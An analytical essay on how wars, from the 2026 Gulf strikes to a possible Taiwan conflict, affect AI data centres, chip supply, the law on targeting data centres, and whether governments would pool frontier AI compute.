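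The strikes have raised the cost of building in the Gulf, but some companies are going ahead. Microsoft is building a 200-megawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and in August Microsoft and Amazon said they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. Gulf governments have money and grant permits quickly, and adding defences may be cheaper than starting again elsewhere.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

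The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects data centres as civilian objects. A data centre loses this protection only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol, but lawyers generally regard these rules as binding on all states by custom.

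A data centre that runs an army's targeting software as well as a bank's accounts can meet both conditions. The attacker must still do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians. It must call off the attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the military advantage. Cloud computing makes that comparison difficult. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an "object" that the law protects, and about how much weight to give the later effects of an outage, such as a hospital losing its records.

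The state-run Iranian agency Mehr News argues in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that a data centre serving both the economy and the military loses its civilian immunity. That is roughly right about the first stage of the legal test, but it leaves out the attacker's other duties, including the duty to establish a target's role before striking. By Iran's own account, it may have neglected that duty in March. Its Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

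In July Iran argued more conventionally that Amazon supplies cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon holds Pentagon contracts, but they don't show what any particular building in Bahrain was used for. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also goes further than its evidence. It notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran, and concludes that the cloud serving Gulf banks was processing targeting data too. But AWS has data centres all over the world and keeps classified American work in separate regions. Iran's case would be much stronger if the Gulf buildings did handle military work, but neither side has published evidence that would settle whether they did. The advantage of hitting the Bahraini site in July is also doubtful, because it was already offline.

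A bank's computers are civilian unless they contribute to military action. The US government takes a broader view of military targets than most others and includes some economic assets that sustain a war effort. Under either view, outsiders can't judge whether the reported American strike on a bank's data centre in Tehran was lawful without knowing what the data centre did for Iran's armed forces.

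Defenders also have a duty to keep military objectives away from civilians and civilian property as far as feasible. A government that puts its army's servers in a commercial data centre makes that harder and exposes the centre's other customers to an attack that may be lawful.

### How Ukraine moved its data

Before 2022, Ukrainian law required government data to stay on servers inside the country, many of them in government buildings. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, parliament passed a law letting government bodies use commercial clouds. In March, the cabinet allowed them to store data abroad for as long as martial law lasted. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and officials filled them with land, tax and other public records. PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, moved its operations to the cloud in less than 45 days.

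Microsoft reported in June 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data centre early in the war, so CNN was wrong to call physical attacks on data centres unique to 2026. Ukraine began changing its rules before the missiles arrived, whereas the UAE made its exceptions afterwards. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia are now exploring "digital embassies", which are servers in another country that remain under the law of the state whose data they hold. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg for several years.

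AI models can move even faster than government records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, sending it would take

(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^10 bits a second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. An unfinished training run takes up several times more space, but engineers could still send it abroad within hours and resume the work there.

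AI systems moved to another country would need chips there. At the ratio of chips to power that Colossus had in 2025, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 130,000 chips. These sit in racks that can weigh more than a tonne each and are connected by many cables and cooling pipes. Aircraft could carry the racks out in weeks, but nobody could switch them on without 200 megawatts of spare power and a building able to cool them. Semafor quotes a consultant who wants contracts that would let critical AI systems move to allied countries "within minutes". Software could move that quickly if someone kept enough chips free in the other country, which is expensive while chips are scarce.

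### Dependence on Taiwan

Owners who lose chips in a war have to order replacements, most of which come from Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and still produces most of them in Taiwan. It earned about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025, according to the research firm TrendForce. A 2024 study for the American chip industry found that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced category of processors in 2022, and South Korea had the rest.

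A Chinese blockade might be enough to halt TSMC's chip production without an attack on its plants, which need steady electricity, imported gases and chemicals, and foreign engineers to service the machines. Capturing the plants would not guarantee China any chips either. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could disable those machines remotely.

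The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona, where its first plant began large-scale production in late 2024. In October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell AI chips from that plant. But the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. The table shows how far each production step had moved, based on company plans as of early 2026.

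| Step | Main location | Progress in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced processors | Taiwan | One TSMC plant in production; a second due in 2027 |
| Advanced packaging of AI chips | Taiwan | Amkor plant in Arizona due to start production in 2028 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK Hynix plant in Indiana due in 2028, to assemble the memory |

Until the packaging plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up many of the AI chips made in Arizona. The American plants would still need memory from South Korea, which would be close to the fighting.

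### Gas from the Gulf

The Iran war also threatened chipmaking because East Asian chipmakers depend on the Gulf for energy and helium. Iran fired heavily on its neighbours' refineries and oil exports, according to CNN. Taiwan generates almost half its electricity from natural gas. It imports nearly all of that gas by sea, and before the war roughly a third came from Qatar. Its storage tanks hold less than two weeks' supply. TSMC uses nearly a tenth of the island's electricity, so a long interruption in gas shipments could force the government to choose between supplying power to its main export industry and supplying other users.

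Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which it separates from natural gas. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and to detect leaks. Helium is hard to stockpile because the liquid slowly boils away even in insulated containers. In 2017 Qatar had to close its helium plants temporarily when neighbouring states cut off trade.

Wartime shortages of chipmaking gases don't always stop production. Ukraine supplied about half the world's chip-grade neon, which is used in the lasers that print circuits, until its two main producers shut down in March 2022. Prices rose steeply, but chipmakers used up stocks, recycled more gas and found other suppliers. A brief helium shortage probably wouldn't stop production either, because chipmakers would outbid users who need it less.

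### A year without new chips

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and that, with normal supplies, the total doubles every year. If a war stops a fraction *f* of new supply for one year, then at the end of that year

share of the expected stock = (2 − *f*) ÷ 2.

If the supply of new chips stops completely (*f* = 1), the world has 100 units instead of 200. If factories elsewhere kept a tenth of the supply going, it would have 110 units, or 55 per cent of what it would have had without the disruption. If supply stopped completely and 5 per cent of the existing chips also broke down, 95 units would remain, slightly less than half. Once growth resumed at the old rate, the world would remain about a year behind.

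A halt in chip supply favours whoever already has the most chips. Suppose country A has 70 units and country B has 10, and their orders would have taken them to 100 and 60 by the end of the year. The halt keeps A's lead at seven to one, when it would otherwise have shrunk to less than two to one. Countries that are building late, such as the UAE and EU members, would lose more than the American cloud companies.

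A short halt would also preserve most of the American lead over China. Chinese factories might keep working, but at the output Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would add fewer than 4 units in the example. A halt of many years would help China more, especially if its factories improved while TSMC's stood idle.

AI would still improve during a halt in chip production, because researchers could find ways to train better models on the same chips. But existing data centres would become much more valuable to their owners and to an enemy. Amazon can order new equipment for its data centres in the Emirates today, but during a halt a single successful drone attack could destroy chips that no one could replace.

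## Where frontier AI would be developed in wartime

A government that could not replace lost chips might try to combine the ones its companies already had. It would have to choose between moving the work to one protected site and linking the chips where they were. The choice would depend partly on the project's size.

### How large a single project could be

In the Epoch AI article *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project as one that the US government starts, that brings private resources such as chips under one organisation, and that spends a share of GDP on compute similar to the peak share spent on the Manhattan or Apollo programme. They assume ample money and political support, and ask what physical limits would allow by the end of 2027. They do not predict or recommend such a project.

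Their first calculation starts from the budget. Spending 0.8 per cent of GDP would provide $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware. Each dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second at first and 30 per cent more each year. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, and a less precise number format doubles that speed:

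0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

The second calculation, based on projected Nvidia sales, puts the US total at the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. On the same assumptions, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho's main result is 2 × 10^29 operations, about 500 times as many as xAI used to train Grok 3, the largest model at the time. If the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, companies would reach that size in the middle of 2029, nearly two years after the project.

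Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7,400 MW, more than New York City uses on average. They think gas-fired plants already planned for 2027 could supply it at a single site. The figure is probably too low, because it appears to count only 40 per cent of the chips' rated power, and a chip doing 40 per cent of its maximum work still draws most of its full power. At full rated power, the project would need about 18,500 MW, which would be much harder to deliver to one place. Berg and Ho also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act's requisitioning authority expired in 1953.

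Even with enough chips and power, engineers can't safely jump to a training run 500 times larger. They normally test their methods on a series of smaller runs, each of which takes time. Berg and Ho cite GPT-4.5, which took more time and work to train than OpenAI had expected.

### Money is no longer the main shortage

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* calculates that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached 0.4 per cent of GDP in their most expensive year. Berg and Ho's 0.8 per cent for the Apollo period covers all of NASA. The four largest American technology companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, and US GDP is roughly $32 trillion:

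$730 billion ÷ $32 trillion ≈ 2.3 per cent.

That is almost six times the peak share of either programme and nearly three times NASA's. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimated the share at about 2 per cent in June, when the companies' plans were smaller. Some of the money goes on warehouses or sites abroad, and the companies are competing with each other. But even half of the money would exceed the spending level in Berg and Ho's definition.

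Replacing this money would be a much larger commitment for the government than the Manhattan Project or Apollo was. Those programmes took 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent of federal spending in their peak years, while the companies' plans equal about a tenth of federal spending today. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, so neither had to earn money, whereas AI companies are building for civilian buyers.

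A wartime government could still make construction faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. They estimated that in the United States a year's delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the site's value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. The figures depend on many uncertain assumptions, but delay was the most expensive obstacle they tested. Most of the delay comes from waiting for power. GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold all it can make through 2028, and large transformers in North America take more than two years on average to arrive. A priority order would move an AI project up both queues, but it wouldn't increase the number of turbines, so a power company or another data centre would have to wait longer.

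The state could also provide better security. In a letter on strategic computing, OpenAI argued that defending American infrastructure against more capable AI hacking requires secure compute as well as strong models. OpenAI has an interest in selling those models, but its argument is consistent with what security specialists told Harris and Harris. The government could also make rival companies combine their chips.

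### What pooling would gain

Suppose four companies have equal amounts of compute. Combined, they have at most four times as much as any one of them. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, each company would reach that level by itself after

12 × ln(4) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 10 months.

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would provide four to five times the largest project's compute, equivalent to about a year of progress. The gain is slightly smaller in practice because the companies have unequal amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five leading American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI, the largest user, had 1.7 million. Pooling would have multiplied OpenAI's compute by 3.6, equivalent to between nine and ten months of progress.

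The gain depends on how fast training compute grows. If it grew only threefold a year, the four equal companies would gain 15 months. The gain also comes only once. After the merger, the project would need new chips to keep increasing its training compute, just as the separate companies did.

A company could get about half of this benefit without merging. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. Switching that half to research and training would double the compute available for them, which is worth about five months at fivefold annual growth. It would also end the income that pays for the chips.

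*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario by a group of forecasters, attributes about half of AI progress to more compute and half to better methods. By that estimate, ten months' growth in compute would add about five months of overall progress if methods improved no faster than they otherwise would.

A merged project might improve its methods faster because each company has discoveries that the others lack. Sharing them could help as much as combining the companies' chips, though nobody outside the companies can measure how much their methods differ. Researchers could also stop repeating each other's experiments. But a merged project might choose one approach too early, whereas competing companies try several, and some of the best researchers might leave.

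The hardware would also be difficult to combine. Google trains on chips it designs itself, Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and each type needs different software. Engineers would have to rewrite programs or give each type of chip a separate job, such as producing training data. A merger that took six months to organise would use up more than half of a ten-month gain.

### Choosing a site

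A wartime project would probably use existing power supplies at first. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an American AI data centre typically takes about two years from approval to operation, not counting the early search for land and permits. The first 147 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, came online in 13 months. New power stations that feed the public grid take much longer. For those seeking a connection in 2024, the median wait was 30 months for approval and another 35 months before they started selling electricity.

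The government could avoid some of that delay by expanding a site already under construction and diverting electricity from other users. Berg and Ho estimate that raising Abilene to 7,400 MW would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity. A similar expansion at Homer City, a former coal plant in Pennsylvania, would take about 6 per cent of that state's capacity. If the project needed 18,500 MW, these shares would be several times greater. On-site gas turbines are a quicker source of power, but they cost more to run, and companies have little experience using them to power sites of several thousand megawatts.

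A remote site makes secrecy easier, as it did at Los Alamos, but AI researchers don't need to be near their chips. Staff in San Francisco already run training on clusters in other states. A government worried about spies could cut a cluster off from the internet and allow access only from a few guarded offices, at least one of them in a city where researchers want to live. Moving everyone to the cluster would protect methods better but lose more staff. Neither arrangement would hide the site's power lines and cooling equipment from satellites.

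Distance from the enemy may conflict with the other requirements. Finland ranks just behind the United Arab Emirates and the United States in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' list of places to build, but it shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia. Canada ranks close to Finland and is much harder for an enemy to reach. But distance doesn't stop sabotage. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at bases as far away as Siberia. A data centre in Indiana would need protection against similar attacks.

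A single site is easier to guard and allows short, fast connections between chips. Several sites can draw on more power stations, and an attack on one need not destroy the whole project. But each site that holds the full model is another place where a spy could steal it, and the fibre cables between sites also need guarding.

### Training one model at distant sites

To train a model at two sites, engineers can put a copy at each and divide the data between them. Each site calculates its adjustments to the weights and sends them to the other, and both then apply the average. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes for each adjustment, would require each site to send 2 terabytes every time. If this happened every 20 seconds, the link would have to carry

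(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 20 seconds = 800 gigabits a second.

A dedicated optical fibre can carry many times that. The signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back, which adds little to a step lasting 20 seconds. The bigger problems are the cost of the fibre and equipment, and the risk that a fault at one site can leave the chips at the others idle.

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centres, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used more than one data centre to train GPT-4.5. Neither company gave the distances between sites, so they may have been close together. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network connecting its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and said that they would be able to train a single model together. The announcement describes what Microsoft intended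 to do and does not show how efficiently the sites work together on a full frontier training run.

Researchers have also found ways to reduce communication between sites. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind had groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In tests on very small models, this cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. A year later the company Prime Intellect used the method to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers in several countries. The run took roughly 6 × 10^22 operations, several thousand times fewer than Grok 3's training. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works as well at frontier scale.

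*AI 2027* goes further than this evidence. In its scenario, the leading American company has campuses across the country by late 2025, linked by billions of dollars' worth of fibre that lets them work almost as if they were next door to each other. The public cases make this technically plausible, but they don't show that a government could quickly join clusters that rival companies built separately, with different chips, software and network equipment.

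### What *AI 2027* forecasts for China and the United States

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has China centralise AI development first. In mid-2026 its leader begins to nationalise AI research. Companies start sharing ideas, and over the following year their best researchers merge into a group led by the fictional company DeepCent. The government builds a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends it more than 80 per cent of new chips. By February 2027 the site has 40 per cent of China's AI compute.

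The US government leaves its companies separate for longer. In February 2027 the president decides against nationalisation for now, because his advisers think it would ruin the industry. Chinese spies then steal the leading American model. The government tightens security at OpenBrain, the leading company, and the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. By August the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from lagging companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Under the pooling formula, that gain would be worth about seven months at fivefold annual growth. The plan is legally doubtful now that the act's requisition power has expired.

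The scenario put China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12 per cent in mid-2026, close to the 11 per cent that Europe 2031 derived from Epoch AI's data. Its forecast that the Chinese government would begin to merge the country's AI companies has been less accurate. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of this, and Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek remained separate.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan continues work on a national network for pooling computing resources, according to Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China in DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan. She interprets this as an attempt to get more out of scarce hardware. Such a network sends jobs to idle machines rather than putting most of the country's chips in one laboratory. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence is already a top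 priority in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. If he is right, the government may have a reason to merge projects later, but this is not evidence of a merger.

The dates in *AI 2027* were always tentative. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's authors, has China recognising the importance of AI around early 2027, about half a year later than in the scenario. In July 2025 the authors pushed back by a year and a half their median forecast for an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. According to a November 2025 note, 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and their median forecasts were later. The missed date for Chinese centralisation therefore counts against the scenario's timetable more than against its account of what a frightened government might do. The scenario's American contingency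 plan is not due until August 2027.

### Three cases

The following forecasts are inferences from the evidence on spending, power, law and chip supply. They do not appear in this form in any of the sources, and all three cases exclude nuclear war.

| Case | Likely country | Kind of site | Likely controller | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry without fighting | United States | New commercial campuses, some linked by fibre | Companies, under more government conditions | Investors keep paying |
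| Regional war like that of 2026 | United States, with less growth in the Gulf | Mostly the same American campuses | Companies, with some capacity reserved for the armed forces | The war does not stop chip production |
| War over Taiwan | United States, with a smaller Chinese effort | Existing large clusters under heavier guard | Government decides who uses the chips; companies run them | The chip shortage lasts longer than the merger takes |

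**Rivalry without fighting.** The United States hosts about three-quarters of the computing capacity in the main public dataset and builds faster than most countries. Europe could not easily take its place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. China's best developers would probably continue to use both domestic sites and chips in South-East Asia.

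American companies would keep control of frontier AI development as long as they could pay for the next generation of clusters. Even without a military crisis, a loss of investor confidence might lead the government to finance new sites and own part of them, as it did with many factories in the Second World War.

The attacks in the Gulf made building there riskier without damaging the American sites where most frontier training takes place. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a data centre in the UAE was originally worth about 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States. A six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of capital spending made it worth 1.7 per cent less. With a year's delay and insurance at 1 per cent, it was worth 7.8 per cent less, and the UAE dropped to sixth of the ten countries in the model.

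Those scenarios may be too mild. The paper cites an estimate that war-risk insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for every $100 million insured, five times the rate in its worse scenario, although owners need not insure a site's full value. New projects would probably shift toward the United States and perhaps Canada, while Gulf governments would pay to protect sites they had already started. A longer war could still harm AI training in the United States indirectly if it cut off the gas and helium that Asian chipmakers need.

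Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off a national project's supply of Nvidia chips just when the government most wanted such a project. The war would also make pooling companies' chips more valuable, which is the strongest case for a government AI project. In normal conditions, separate companies would reach the merged project's size within about ten months by buying more chips. If the supply stopped, they could not, and the merged project would keep its advantage for as long as the shortage lasted.

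The length of the war matters most. If the merger took six months and the training run another 100 days, the new model would arrive more than nine months after the decision to merge. In a shorter war it would come too late, and officials would do better to give the armed forces more chips for running existing models. Even in a long war, the armed forces would compete with the training project for chips. The government would probably need to ration computing between them, while the companies' engineers continued to operate the machines.

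China would face the same choice with fewer chips, especially if it lost access to data centres abroad. Its government could order a merger more easily than Washington could, but it would have to combine Nvidia chips with several Chinese designs.

Both governments would probably leave most of their chips where they were, guard the largest sites more heavily and connect the sites that could work together. Neither would have a good reason to collect all its chips in one place, since few sites could power them and one attack could destroy too many.
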